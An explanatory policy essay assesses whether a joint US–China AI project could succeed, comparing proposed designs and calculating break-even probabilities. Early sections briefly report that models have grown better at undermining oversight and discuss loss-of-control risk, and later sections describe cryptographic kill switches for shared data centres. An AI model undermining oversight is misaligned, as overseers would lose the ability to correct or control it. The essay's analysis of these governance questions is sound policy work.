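# A joint US–China AI project: whether it could work, and how likely success must be to justify trying

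## What a joint US–China AI project would be, and what the alternatives are

A joint US–China AI project would be an organisation that develops the most advanced artificial intelligence, with both governments funding it, overseeing it and using what it builds. The idea is that two rivals who each fear the other getting powerful AI first could build it together and have it at the same time. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that the two countries should jointly back the best AI laboratory in the world. The US and China now hold official talks on AI, but press reports of them mention no joint development project.

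Whether such a project is a good idea depends on what a government would do otherwise. Each government has roughly four options. It can race to build the most powerful AI first, with no agreed limits. It can restrain itself alone, slowing or stopping its own most advanced AI work whatever the other country does. It can seek a pause agreement, under which both countries slow or stop that work but do not collaborate on it. Or it can seek a joint project.

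A government can decide on its own to race or hold back. A pause agreement or a joint project also needs the other government's consent, so one government can only try to get one, and it may fail. This is much of why the proposal is hard to judge.

An AI project among US allies isn't really a fifth option, because it would leave out China and the rivalry would remain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a US-led project to which allies would contribute money and resources, and a second-best version that the allies would build without the United States.

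### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do, though writers set the threshold differently. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, let each contributor define AGI. Most gave similar definitions, describing a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy.

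Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House has used "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI in general since September 2026, so a headline about a superintelligence pact may be about ordinary AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on the same talks, which the American text calls an "SI Dialogue" and the Chinese text calls an "AI Dialogue".

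Many safety researchers worry most about loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The report says that expert opinion on its likelihood varies greatly, and that models have become better at planning and at undermining oversight since January 2025. Barnett and Scher (2025) are near the high end of that range. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that now campaigns on this danger.

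"Racing" is the loosest of these words, and some writers doubt that it describes what the two countries are doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States built and promoted almost all of the story that China is sprinting to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents a similar case, in which the real race to AGI is mainly between US-based companies. American policy has also been inconsistent. The US government repeatedly loosened its export controls on AI chips, then tightened them just before the two presidents met in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

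If the doubters are right that China is not yet racing, the alternative to cooperation is currently a race among American companies rather than the usual picture of a race between the two countries. The danger would still be real. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the belief that it is already racing takes hold.

### Why people fear both losing the race and running it

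The fear of losing is partly military and partly political. Goldstein and Salib grant that the winner of an AI race might gain unassailable military dominance, and that second place could mean annihilation if war then broke out. The political argument is that democracies should have AGI before authoritarian states do. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) attribute that view to Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who lead the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. They also quote the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb.

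People who fear the race itself worry about what might happen before anyone wins. A country that sees itself falling behind has a reason to attack, since that may be its last chance to stop the leader. Each side also has a reason to spend less on safety, because caution slows it down. In one of the papers RAND published, Brundage argues that commercial pressure already leads AI companies to cut corners in this way. Coming first would not protect a country from an AI that nobody can control. Goldstein and Salib point out that such an AI might itself hold a decisive military advantage over both countries.

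The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same RAND collection, does not accept these premises and thinks nuclear deterrence will survive AGI. A disarming first strike would have to work perfectly without any realistic test, against a defender who can use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and cut systems off from outside networks. If he is right, a country can come second and survive, which makes racing much less urgent. Cooperation also becomes somewhat less urgent, since a joint project is partly insurance against defeat. But Karl Mueller argues in his paper that leaders act on what they believe, so a leader who wrongly expects a disarming strike may still attack first.

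Sarah Kreps goes further and suggests that speed could help. She thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI when neither side knows what the other has, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. But her argument depends on transparency at least as much as speed, and a country trying to win has good reasons to hide its progress.

### What a pause would give up

If racing to build AI is dangerous, the obvious remedy is to stop, so anyone who prefers the more complicated option of a joint project needs to explain why. If only one country stops, it removes its own contribution to the risk but leaves the other free to carry on.

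Stopping frontier AI development together would avoid that, but Goldstein and Salib reject this option by comparing it with nuclear arms control. A state that gives up missiles can spend the money on housing or hospitals, but a state that gives up frontier AI also loses the science, medicine and wealth the same systems would have produced, because nobody builds a separate frontier model for war. A joint project is supposed to keep those benefits while removing the rivalry.

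Barnett and Scher take the opposite view. They rate four futures using their own judgment, and these ratings help show what a joint project would have to achieve.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project that races | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development under light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
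| Rivals slow each other by threatening sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" here means the world gets stuck with bad values or conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher accept that a halt would delay AI's benefits. They want the halt to last until researchers have good reason to believe work can resume safely, which they think could take decades.

None of the four futures is a joint US–China project. A joint project would presumably carry a lower risk of war than a national one, since neither country would be left behind. Its risk of losing control is harder to estimate, and the choice between a pause and a joint project probably depends on it. If haste causes most of the danger, two partners with no rival to beat can slow down, and a joint project would provide much of the safety of a pause. But it would do little to prevent an accident if nobody knows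 how to control superintelligence at any speed now on offer.

### From talks to joint development

"Cooperation" can mean anything from holding a meeting to merging AI projects. It helps to rank the options by how much commitment they require and to give each a test of success.

| Level | What the two countries do | What success would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Officials exchange views on risks and benefits | Meetings continue and clear up misunderstandings |
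| Incident channel | Each side warns the other of serious AI incidents | A warning arrives in time and the recipient believes it |
| Shared safety research | Researchers develop common ways to test and control AI | Both countries use the results |
| Mutual limits | Both governments restrict frontier development | Both keep to the limits, and each can tell that the other does |
| Joint development | Both governments fund, oversee and use one frontier project | The project stays at the frontier, and neither country secretly builds something better |

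Success at one level is only weak evidence of success at the next, because each level requires something new. Talks require little of either side, and either can walk out. An incident channel requires a government to admit that something went wrong, perhaps in a laboratory it would prefer to keep secret. Even with the channel they agreed on in September 2026, the two sides have left open which incidents would call for its use and what each would tell the other, as Berkowitz noted.

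Safety research needs more openness about methods, but it can be done without revealing how to build a stronger model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) illustrates the subject matter, with chapters on evaluating systems, assessing the risk of losing control and verifying that a system works as specified. However, it is much easier to agree on a list of problems than to open one's laboratories to a rival to solve them.

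The two countries could do all of this while still racing each other on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has described a dialogue in which they would share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Agreeing to such measures would not be a sign that they are about to build AI together.

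Once cooperation extends to mutual limits, each side has to give up its chance of winning and can gain by cheating. Joint development requires even more. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says a global development project might follow an agreement on limits, as one possible condition for relaxing them. Such a project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination between states, and might become powerful relative to any one of its members.

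The same analysis assumes that the restrictions would stay in force for everyone outside the project. A joint project offers little security if either partner can run a better one on the side, so a workable version has to include mutual limits. The probability of achieving one therefore can't be higher than the probability that the two countries agree on such limits and keep them. But a joint project gives both governments something they want, while a pause only requires them to go without it, and this might lead them to accept limits they would otherwise refuse.

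### Whether cooperation is better, and whether trying for it is

Comparing uncertain options requires some notion of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 30% chance of paying $100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 0.3 × $100 + 0.7 × $0 = $30.

The forum post *counter considerations on ai arms races* separates two claims that advocates of racing tend to conflate: that the United States would finish a race ahead of China, and that racing would leave it better off than some other strategy would. Both countries can finish a race worse off than they began, even if one is ahead. Only the second claim bears on the decision, so the values should measure how well off the United States would be under each strategy.

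Now suppose that a government scores the possible futures from 0 to 100. It gives racing 60 and a joint project that works 90. (The numbers are invented, to show the arithmetic.) Is cooperation better than racing? Plainly, by 90 to 60. But no government can choose the 90. It can choose to attempt a joint project, and the value of the attempt depends on the chance of success and on the fallback, meaning what the country does if the attempt fails. Say the chance is 30%, and that after a failure the country goes back to racing with some time lost, a future worth 50:

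0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62

The attempt narrowly beats racing. Suppose instead that failure does more damage, because the rival has used the negotiations to catch up or has learned valuable secrets, and the fallback is worth only 40:

0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 40 = 55

Now racing wins. The project is as good as before and its chance of success has not changed.

So a person can believe that a joint project would be far better than a race and still sensibly advise against trying for one. An attempt can also be worth making even though it will probably fail, as in the first calculation. The two governments' distrust of each other therefore doesn't settle whether to try, and neither does how well things would go if they trusted each other.

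It would help to specify the project first, because nobody could estimate the probability that "cooperation" in general would succeed. The next step is to calculate how likely success must be to justify trying, preferably before looking at the evidence, so that nobody chooses a threshold to suit the answer. The evidence would come from earlier joint projects, each side's incentives, the means of checking on each side, and politics. The remaining steps are to estimate the probability of success, test how much the estimate changes under different assumptions, and then choose what to do.

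## Specifying the project: members, control and shared access

A joint US–China AI project could take very different forms. China might buy a minority stake in an American AI company, which would change very little. Or both countries might hand all their frontier work to a single institution, which would change a great deal but be much harder to agree on. Both the probability of success and its value depend on the design, so an estimate for one design can't be applied to the other.

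Neither government appears to have proposed a design for a joint project. Their September 2026 agreement provides only for talks and an incident channel (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The detailed proposals come from academics and independent researchers.

### What a design has to settle

Membership matters most, and Western and Chinese institutions tend to choose members on opposite principles. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of an AI body that China has proposed, finds that the Western model requires members to share common values, while WAICO would admit states whatever their political system. A project that includes China can't use the Western rule if those values are democratic ones. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) instead proposes a partnership of "bridge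 powers", citing the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. That might give those countries more influence, but it wouldn't make the US and China partners.

Voting is awkward when there are two main partners. If each has half the votes, every serious disagreement ends in deadlock. If one has 51%, it can always outvote the other. Other countries could hold the deciding votes, but then both governments would have to trust them.

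Someone also has to hold the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model or train it further. A country without a copy can still use the model over the internet, but only as long as the holder allows it. The choice of site raises a similar worry, because the host country can seize whatever is on its territory.

Finally, the members have to decide whether to ban frontier training outside the project. Most proposals for such a ban set a limit in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. A government might also prevent outside training indirectly. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that if the US government took control of enough computing power for its own project, American companies might have too little left for frontier training.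 This would not restrict training in China.

### Goldstein and Salib's joint lab

Goldstein and Salib would begin by merging two of the most successful AI labs, one from each country. For example, they would combine OpenAI with the Chinese company DeepSeek into "OpenSeek". The new lab would pool the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of both, and attract the best researchers in either country with the highest pay and the most resources. Both governments would channel their AI investments into it so that it could quickly acquire the world's largest stock of computing power.

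The lab would train one base model, then fine-tune it (train it a little further) into an American version and a Chinese version, each suited to its country's politics and values. The two countries would also get roughly equal shares of inference compute, the computing power that runs a finished model. Inference compute limits how many copies can work at once, so a country with 10,000 times less of it could run 10,000 times fewer copies.

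The case for this arrangement starts with the fact that software costs almost nothing to copy. If the United States develops a better model, it can let China catch up by giving it a copy, and still have its own. In principle, the two countries could end the race by promising to share, but neither could trust the promise because the other might hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib propose to solve this by making the joint lab the best in the world. As long as it stays the best, each country knows that it is at the frontier because it uses the lab's models.

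The plan doesn't specify where the lab would be, who would hold the weights, or how the two governments would settle a dispute over whether a model is safe enough to release. It also doesn't call for a ban on frontier training elsewhere. That makes it harder for the joint lab to be more careful than two racing countries would be, as its proponents expect, because a lab that has to remain the best in the world can't stop for long while others are free to overtake it.

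### Whether equal models would mean equal power

Goldstein and Salib are right that sharing a model does little for a country that can't run many copies of it, but equalising compute is a far bigger concession than sharing software. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 80 units of inference compute and China has 20. With the same model, the United States can run four times as many copies. To split compute equally, it would have to give China 30 units. It would lose the use of those chips, whereas it could share a model and still keep it. Splitting only the lab's own chips wouldn't equalise compute, because each country could run its version on other chips it owned. The deal would have to cover all the compute both countries have, and they would have to keep adjusting it as each built more.

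Even equal compute might not end the competition. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a 2026 essay comparing several plans for cooperation, argues that countries with equally capable AI would still race to use it. The country that automated its industry fastest would pull ahead economically and could quickly turn its AI systems and robots to military work. This seems right, but I'd expect this race to be slower and more visible than a race to build AGI, since factories take time to build and are hard to hide.

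Secret national projects are the harder problem, because they wouldn't have to start from scratch. If each country held the weights, it could copy the shared model, train it further on its own chips and end up with something better than the joint lab had. Goldstein and Salib count leaks between the partners as a benefit, because each researcher's ideas add to what both countries know. But much of what makes the partners equal also makes it easier for either to cheat, since researchers can take the same ideas home to a secret project and an equal share of compute would help to supply its hardware.

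A similar objection came up in the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the two countries agree to slow AI down. One commenter wanted Chinese officials and researchers to always be present in American labs, and vice versa. Another replied that if those labs found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know the method and each could use it in secret. How much this matters depends on how far a secret project could get before the other side noticed, which in turn depends on the means of detection.

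One remedy is to keep the weights in a shared facility and let each country use the model without holding a copy. But then whichever country controls the facility can cut the other off. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a switch that would divide this power. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would keep running only while enough of the countries sent a signed message.

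If the United States and China hold the only two keys, requiring both messages lets either country shut the project down by withholding its own, while requiring only one prevents either from stopping it alone. Adding three neutral countries and requiring four of the five messages would be a compromise, since either rival could stop the project with one neutral country's support. The switch would not affect weights that someone had already copied.

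Goldstein and Salib's other main reason for a joint lab is that disarmament would give up too much. How much it would give up depends on what disarmament means. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt, led by the United States and China, that would preserve access to current, safe AI applications. The *AI 2040* team thinks that AI frozen at today's level would still transform the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did, according to an interview with team member Daniel Kokotajlo (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*).

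So a halt would give up only the benefits that better models would bring beyond those of current ones, perhaps only for a time. Those benefits may still be enormous. Goldstein and Salib's argument is more convincing as a prediction that governments would refuse to give them up than as proof that governments should refuse.

### MAGIC: one project and a ban on the rest

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban training runs elsewhere above a set size, with 10²⁴ FLOP as the suggested limit. They would check each other's enforcement, require cloud-computing companies to block larger runs, and restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The United States and China could champion the project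 together, committing early to let all other countries join.

MAGIC would first try to match the capabilities of existing models with provably safe designs, and only then move slowly to more capable ones. If it couldn't prove a design safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues say nobody understands the internal workings of current models, so the wait could be long. In practice MAGIC might be a pause combined with a research programme. Members would still benefit in the meantime, because MAGIC would begin with narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and could share the results with everyone cheaply.

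MAGIC would also be far more secretive than Goldstein and Salib's lab. Hausenloy and colleagues want a site in a neutral country such as Singapore, computers with no internet connection, and researchers kept to separate parts of the work. MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it, even with member countries. Vetting could hold back, for example, a technique for getting the same ability out of a smaller model, which could make the largest models elsewhere much more capable if it leaked.

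MAGIC can be this cautious because of the ban. *Taking control* (2023), a companion proposal, likewise argues that a global cap on compute would let MAGIC study how to control powerful AI without getting locked into a race.

But the ban works only while computation is a good guide to a model's capability. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* estimates that better methods let developers get roughly ten times as much from the same hardware each year. At that rate, a fixed limit would be a thousand times looser after three years. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time, though each reduction would catch more ordinary AI work. They don't address whether governments would accept a moratorium.

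Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging Western efforts would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. A single project for the whole world raises the same concern, though two governments that distrust each other might watch it more closely than one government would.

### Intelsat for AGI: what Washington might accept

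The philosopher William MacAskill gives more weight to political feasibility. His plan, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is named after Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. The core idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is that other countries would have real influence over a few decisions while the United States would run the project day to day.

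The project would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share sensitive intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of chips. MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes that Washington would refuse to include it, but the project would invite China to join later. He also leaves out Taiwan, to make China more likely to join.

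Members would need the project's approval to train any model above 10²⁷ FLOP, and would have to accept checks to confirm that the model couldn't do much to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. It would use the resulting lead to slow down at dangerous moments.

Votes would follow ownership. The United States would have 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale to later members. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including the constraints on the AI's values, when to deploy a model, and whether to exclude a country, would need two-thirds of the votes. According to MacAskill's summary of the plan, they would also need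 the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

Now suppose China joined and bought the entire 23%. The United States and the other founders would still have 52% + 15% = 67%, just over two-thirds. If they agreed, they could pass any major decision against the votes of China and every other member.

China would also lack the plan's physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches that every founder's leader could use. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt the model. These measures protect the other founders against an American takeover. A country that joined later would not get a kill switch or a part of the weights.

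China could also stay outside the project and stop its frontier training. It would then receive a share of the equity, cheap but restricted access to the models, and a commitment that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it kept training, members would cut it off from all AI-related trade.

Beijing seems unlikely to accept either offer unless it expected to lose the race anyway. MacAskill lists a lower chance of including China, with the risk of racing or conflict, as a disadvantage compared with a project led by the United Nations. His plan might still serve one of its main purposes well, which is to stop the United States from controlling superintelligence alone. Forethought describes the series as work in progress, most of it from research that it doesn't currently plan to continue.

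### Open global investment: shares instead of a state project

Bostrom would spread ownership without an intergovernmental project. In his open global investment model, one or more companies develop AGI, and governments and private investors around the world buy their shares. Rivals of the host country could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Bostrom thinks established property law may be more reliable than a new institution designed for AGI, and that powerful investors in many countries would have reason to defend it. The model roughly resembles the present situation, so it could begin without a treaty.

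A 20% stake might bring very little control. Bostrom describes an example with three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, in which the classes with more votes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Suppose there are 100 shares, one with 1,000 votes and 99 with one vote each, for a total of 1,099 votes. A country with 20 of the one-vote shares would be entitled to 20% of the profits but only 20 ÷ 1,099, or about 1.8%, of the votes.

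The host government would also have power over the company. In the American version, Washington could forbid the company to sell its best models abroad, or seize it. Bostrom suggests treaties, overseas data centres and the key-based switch described above to make seizure harder. But he accepts that countries such as China might pursue their own AGI even if they trusted Washington to respect their shares, because they wouldn't want to depend on a rival for such an important technology. He writes that this kind of participation is "certainly not enough" at present to make them stop, though it might make them feel less urgency.

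He argues that the fair comparison is with other realistic plans, such as an American Manhattan Project, which would give rivals even more reason to race. He also doubts that a joint international project would have a special advantage, since in circumstances where both countries would close their own programmes, they might also be willing to rely on a shared company. But he concedes that China might be more open to closing its programme for an intergovernmental project than for an American corporation. If so, that is a substantial point in favour of a joint project, because closing the national programmes would end the race.

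### Comparing the designs

The two countries could also share knowledge without sharing a lab. In *AI 2040*, they keep separate companies and regulators, prohibit rapid progress driven by automated AI research, and make their frontier research public. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as, at the most basic level, an arms control deal. To make the deal reversible, each country could give its rival kill switches for its new data centres, or build those data centres in third countries. American ones might go in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed if the deal collapsed. This arrangement is a useful comparison for a joint project because it aims at the same balance of power without a merger.

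| Design | China's role | Frontier training outside the project | Control of weights | Main point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Salib's joint lab | Equal partner | No ban proposed | Not specified; each country gets its own version | One partner secretly builds a better model |
| MAGIC | Possible co-leader | Banned above a compute limit | MAGIC, in a secure facility | Governments reject the ban, or someone evades it |
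| Intelsat for AGI | Invited to join after the founders | Members need approval above a compute limit | Divided among the founders | China stays out and races |
| Open global investment | Minority shareholder | Allowed, unless governments add a ban | The company, under its host's laws | Rivals keep their own projects, or the host seizes the company |
| *AI 2040* | Equal party to a treaty | No single project; both countries limit development | Separate companies | The deal collapses and the race resumes |

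Designs that are easier to agree on generally do less to end the race. Open global investment requires the least from governments, and Bostrom expects the race to continue under it. Intelsat for AGI could begin with only the United States and its allies, but China may never join. MAGIC could end the race, but only if every country capable of frontier development gave up its own projects.

The joint lab design requires the country with more chips to give up its advantage, but it leaves a large gap because both countries may still train rival models. Adding a ban would make that training illegal but wouldn't by itself prevent it, and would make the deal harder to reach.

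A joint project that could end the race would therefore need both governments as founders, with neither able to outvote the other on major decisions. Both would need secure access to the models and similar amounts of compute to run them, and both would have to stop frontier training outside the project. Each of these conditions makes success more valuable but agreement less likely, so combining the value of this project with the probability of a looser one would overstate the case for trying.

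## Calculating how likely success must be

In the earlier invented example, with racing worth 60, a working joint project 90 and a failed attempt 50, a 30% chance of success justified trying. A 26% chance would also have been enough, but a 24% chance would not. The break-even probability, here 25%, is the chance of success at which attempting cooperation is worth as much as racing.

To find it, let p be the chance of success, write V for the value of each future, and set the two options equal:

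p × V_joint + (1 − p) × V_fallback = V_race

Solving for p gives:

break-even p = (V_race − V_fallback) ÷ (V_joint − V_fallback)

In the example, the probability of success must be at least (60 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50) = 25%. If the fallback is worth only 40, the minimum rises to (60 − 40) ÷ (90 − 40) = 40%.

The algebra is easy. It is harder to find three values that somebody has tried to justify.

### niplav's simulation

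The pseudonymous blogger niplav attempted this calculation in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* (July 2024). niplav asked whether the United States should race China to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world drastically. On niplav's scale, human extinction is worth 0, and a future in which MAGIC, an international consortium, builds the technology without time pressure is worth 1. MAGIC is the project that Hausenloy and colleagues would protect with a worldwide ban on rivals.

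niplav guessed an extinction risk and a value for each future. The last column below multiplies that value by the chance of survival.

| Future | Extinction risk | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wins a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.640 |
| US abstains, China develops AI alone | 15% | 0.85 | 0.7225 |
| Consortium develops AI | 2% | 1.00 | 0.980 |

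In niplav's estimates, China has a higher risk than the United States because the problem of controlling AI seemed to get less attention there. China could take more care without an American rival, so its risk falls to 15% in that case. The values of the Chinese-led futures are high because niplav expects nearly all governments to handle the distant future badly, so it matters less which of them leads, a view many people would dispute.

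niplav then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain quantity at random many thousands of times and averages the results. Racing averaged 0.754 and abstaining 0.722, so racing won narrowly. In a third strategy, the United States tries to persuade China and its own allies to join the consortium, and leaves China to develop AI alone if they refuse. With a 10% chance of success this averaged 0.748, slightly worse than racing. With a 20% chance it averaged 0.774, slightly better.

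The random draws are independent of each other, so the average results depend only on the averages of the inputs, and anyone can reproduce them by multiplying, as in the table. The spread of the draws does affect how much of a gamble each strategy is. niplav gave the Chinese-led futures such a wide spread that some came out worse than extinction.

niplav concluded that advocating a consortium beats racing if the chance of success is at least 20%. But 20% is only the first tested value that wins. The formula gives the actual threshold:

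(0.7544 − 0.7217) ÷ (0.9800 − 0.7217) = about 13%

The difference matters because the sceptic in the post's dialogue finds a 10% chance of success plausible but a 20% chance too high to believe. Someone who put the chance at 15% would race if they followed the post's headline, but negotiate if they followed its model.

The ranking of racing and abstaining is also sensitive to the risk estimates. One commenter thought that China developing AI alone, without hurry, would be safer than an American winner of a race. If the risk in that case falls from 15% to about 11%, abstaining is as good as racing, and if it falls further, abstaining is better. niplav's own estimates would also have reversed the result. niplav chose the published risks to represent a typical reader, and later gave a personal estimate of roughly 60% for extinction, mostly from races, and 45% without a race. If the risk is 60%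 whichever country wins, racing is worth about 0.35 and abstaining 0.47, so the United States should stop racing even if it has no chance of an agreement.

### Timelines that are now history

The simulation also needed dates, and these now look too late. niplav relied on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and put the median date for American success in a race at about 2037, with the consortium taking 20 years longer. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the median estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo of the *AI 2040* team is now that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Transformative AI is a different milestone, but it would probably follow soon after.

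The American lead may have changed as well. niplav assumed a year, while a July 2026 critique of the AI Futures Project's plan puts it at perhaps eight months.

Earlier dates don't change the values in niplav's table, but they change what an agreement requires. In 2024 the consortium would have postponed something most people thought was far off, whereas now it would postpone something governments might expect within a presidential term. The model assigns no value to those 20 years. niplav asks whether people would be better off living longer before transformative AI or after it, but doesn't answer. Counting the wait as a loss of 0.1 on the same scale would raise the break-even probability from 13% to about 20%.

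### How often the United States wins

The dates also decide who wins. The post's program draws separate dates for the United States and China, each from a distribution covering several decades, so it might draw 2060 for one and 2036 for the other. But most of that spread is uncertainty about how hard transformative AI is to build, and it is equally hard for both countries, so a late date for one should usually mean a late date for the other.

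Drawing the two countries' dates separately turns this shared uncertainty into large, spurious leads. China's one-year lag then has little effect on who wins, so the United States wins only about 53% of races.

niplav noticed the problem and expected it to affect the outcome slightly. A commenter suggested a repair, which is to draw one date for the United States and place China a year behind it, with a standard deviation of one year. The United States then wins whenever the lag comes out above zero, which happens about 84% of the time. Racing becomes more valuable:

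0.84 × 0.855 + 0.16 × 0.640 = 0.821

The break-even probability rises with it, to (0.821 − 0.7225) ÷ (0.98 − 0.7225), or about 38%. That is three times the original figure, even though the change doesn't depend on anyone's views about China or AI risk. niplav later reported linking the two dates and seeing no noticeable difference. The 84% follows directly from the normal distribution, so the revised program may still have sampled the two dates separately, but this is a guess.

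With a lead of eight months instead of a year, and the same standard deviation, the United States wins about 75% of races and the threshold is about 30%. So a shrinking lead strengthens the case for cooperation. An article in Lawfare likewise argues that if the two countries are neck and neck, they should race less rather than more.

Assuming that a Chinese-led future is worth only 0.3, whether or not there was a race, has a similar effect. Even with the dates drawn separately, the threshold becomes about 43%, because a failed attempt at cooperation now leaves the world led by a government the person dreads. With the dates linked, it is about 69%. *China won't win the AI race* grants that somewhat careful choices of this kind can justify racing when there is no coordination, but it calls the argument sloppy and says that governments should still do what they can to coordinate their way out.

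### Negotiating without giving up the race

All these thresholds assume that if the attempt at cooperation fails, the United States stays out of the race and lets China develop AI alone. Commenters on the post objected that hardly anyone recommends this. A country can propose a joint project, keep developing its own AI while the other side declines to sign, and race if the talks collapse. One commenter, who advocates an international project, added that giving up the option of racing would make agreement less likely, since a rival that faces no competition has little reason to negotiate.

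This is the most important correction to the model. The fallback is now the race itself, minus whatever the attempt cost. Call that cost c, so that V_fallback = V_race − c. Substituting this into the first formula gives:

break-even p = c ÷ (V_joint − V_race + c)

Suppose that c is 0.02, a little under 3% of the value of racing. Then the break-even probability is 0.02 ÷ (0.980 − 0.754 + 0.02), or about 8%. With linked dates it is about 11%. The choice of how to draw the dates tripled the threshold earlier, but here it moves the threshold by only three percentage points, because a stronger position in the race also improves the fallback.

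If failure has no downside, any chance of success justifies an attempt. But the formula applies only if the joint project is better than racing; otherwise, no probability of success is high enough to justify trying.

### What a failed attempt costs

The result now depends entirely on c, and 0.02 was an arbitrary figure. Asking what a failed attempt would take away gives a slightly better estimate.

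Failed talks would most obviously use up part of the American lead. In the linked version, the United States starts a year ahead and wins 84% of races. If failed talks use up four months of that year, it wins about 75%, and the value of racing falls from 0.821 to 0.801, so c is almost exactly 0.02. Losing six months makes c 0.032 and raises the threshold from 11% to 17%. If the talks use up the whole year and the race restarts level, c is 0.073 and the threshold is about 32%.

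A longer lead reduces the harm from delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times China's computing power, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. With a two-year lead, the loss from a four-month delay is only about 0.005, so a 4% chance of success is enough to justify trying.

That article's estimate and the eight-month one don't necessarily conflict. One converts an advantage in chips into time, and the other compares the quality of the two countries' models. But someone who wants to know how much would be lost by holding talks has to decide which lead matters.

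The threshold also depends on how bad losing would be. If a Chinese-led future is valued at 0.3, the loss from the same four months is 0.058 rather than 0.02, and the linked threshold roughly doubles, to 21%. Someone who dreads a Chinese victory therefore still needs better odds than other people do, but far less than the 69% required in the abstaining version.

The second part of c is leaked knowledge. Anthropic wants democracies to secure a commanding lead by 2028, partly by restricting China's access to chips and curbing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. On this view, opening American laboratories to Chinese researchers would give away what export controls are meant to protect.

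But most of the exposure would begin after signing, because negotiators can discuss voting rules and inspections without explaining how to train a better model. Astral Codex Ten also argues that most advances in methods spread quickly between the two countries. To the extent that this is right, a leak during the talks would only make a method spread sooner than it otherwise would have.

A narrower lead may also make the resumed race more dangerous, because the leader has less time to spare for safety. In niplav's model, adding two percentage points to the extinction risk of a race lowers expected value by about 0.018, nearly the same as losing four months of lead. Anthropic wants to avoid a neck-and-neck race partly because of this added danger.

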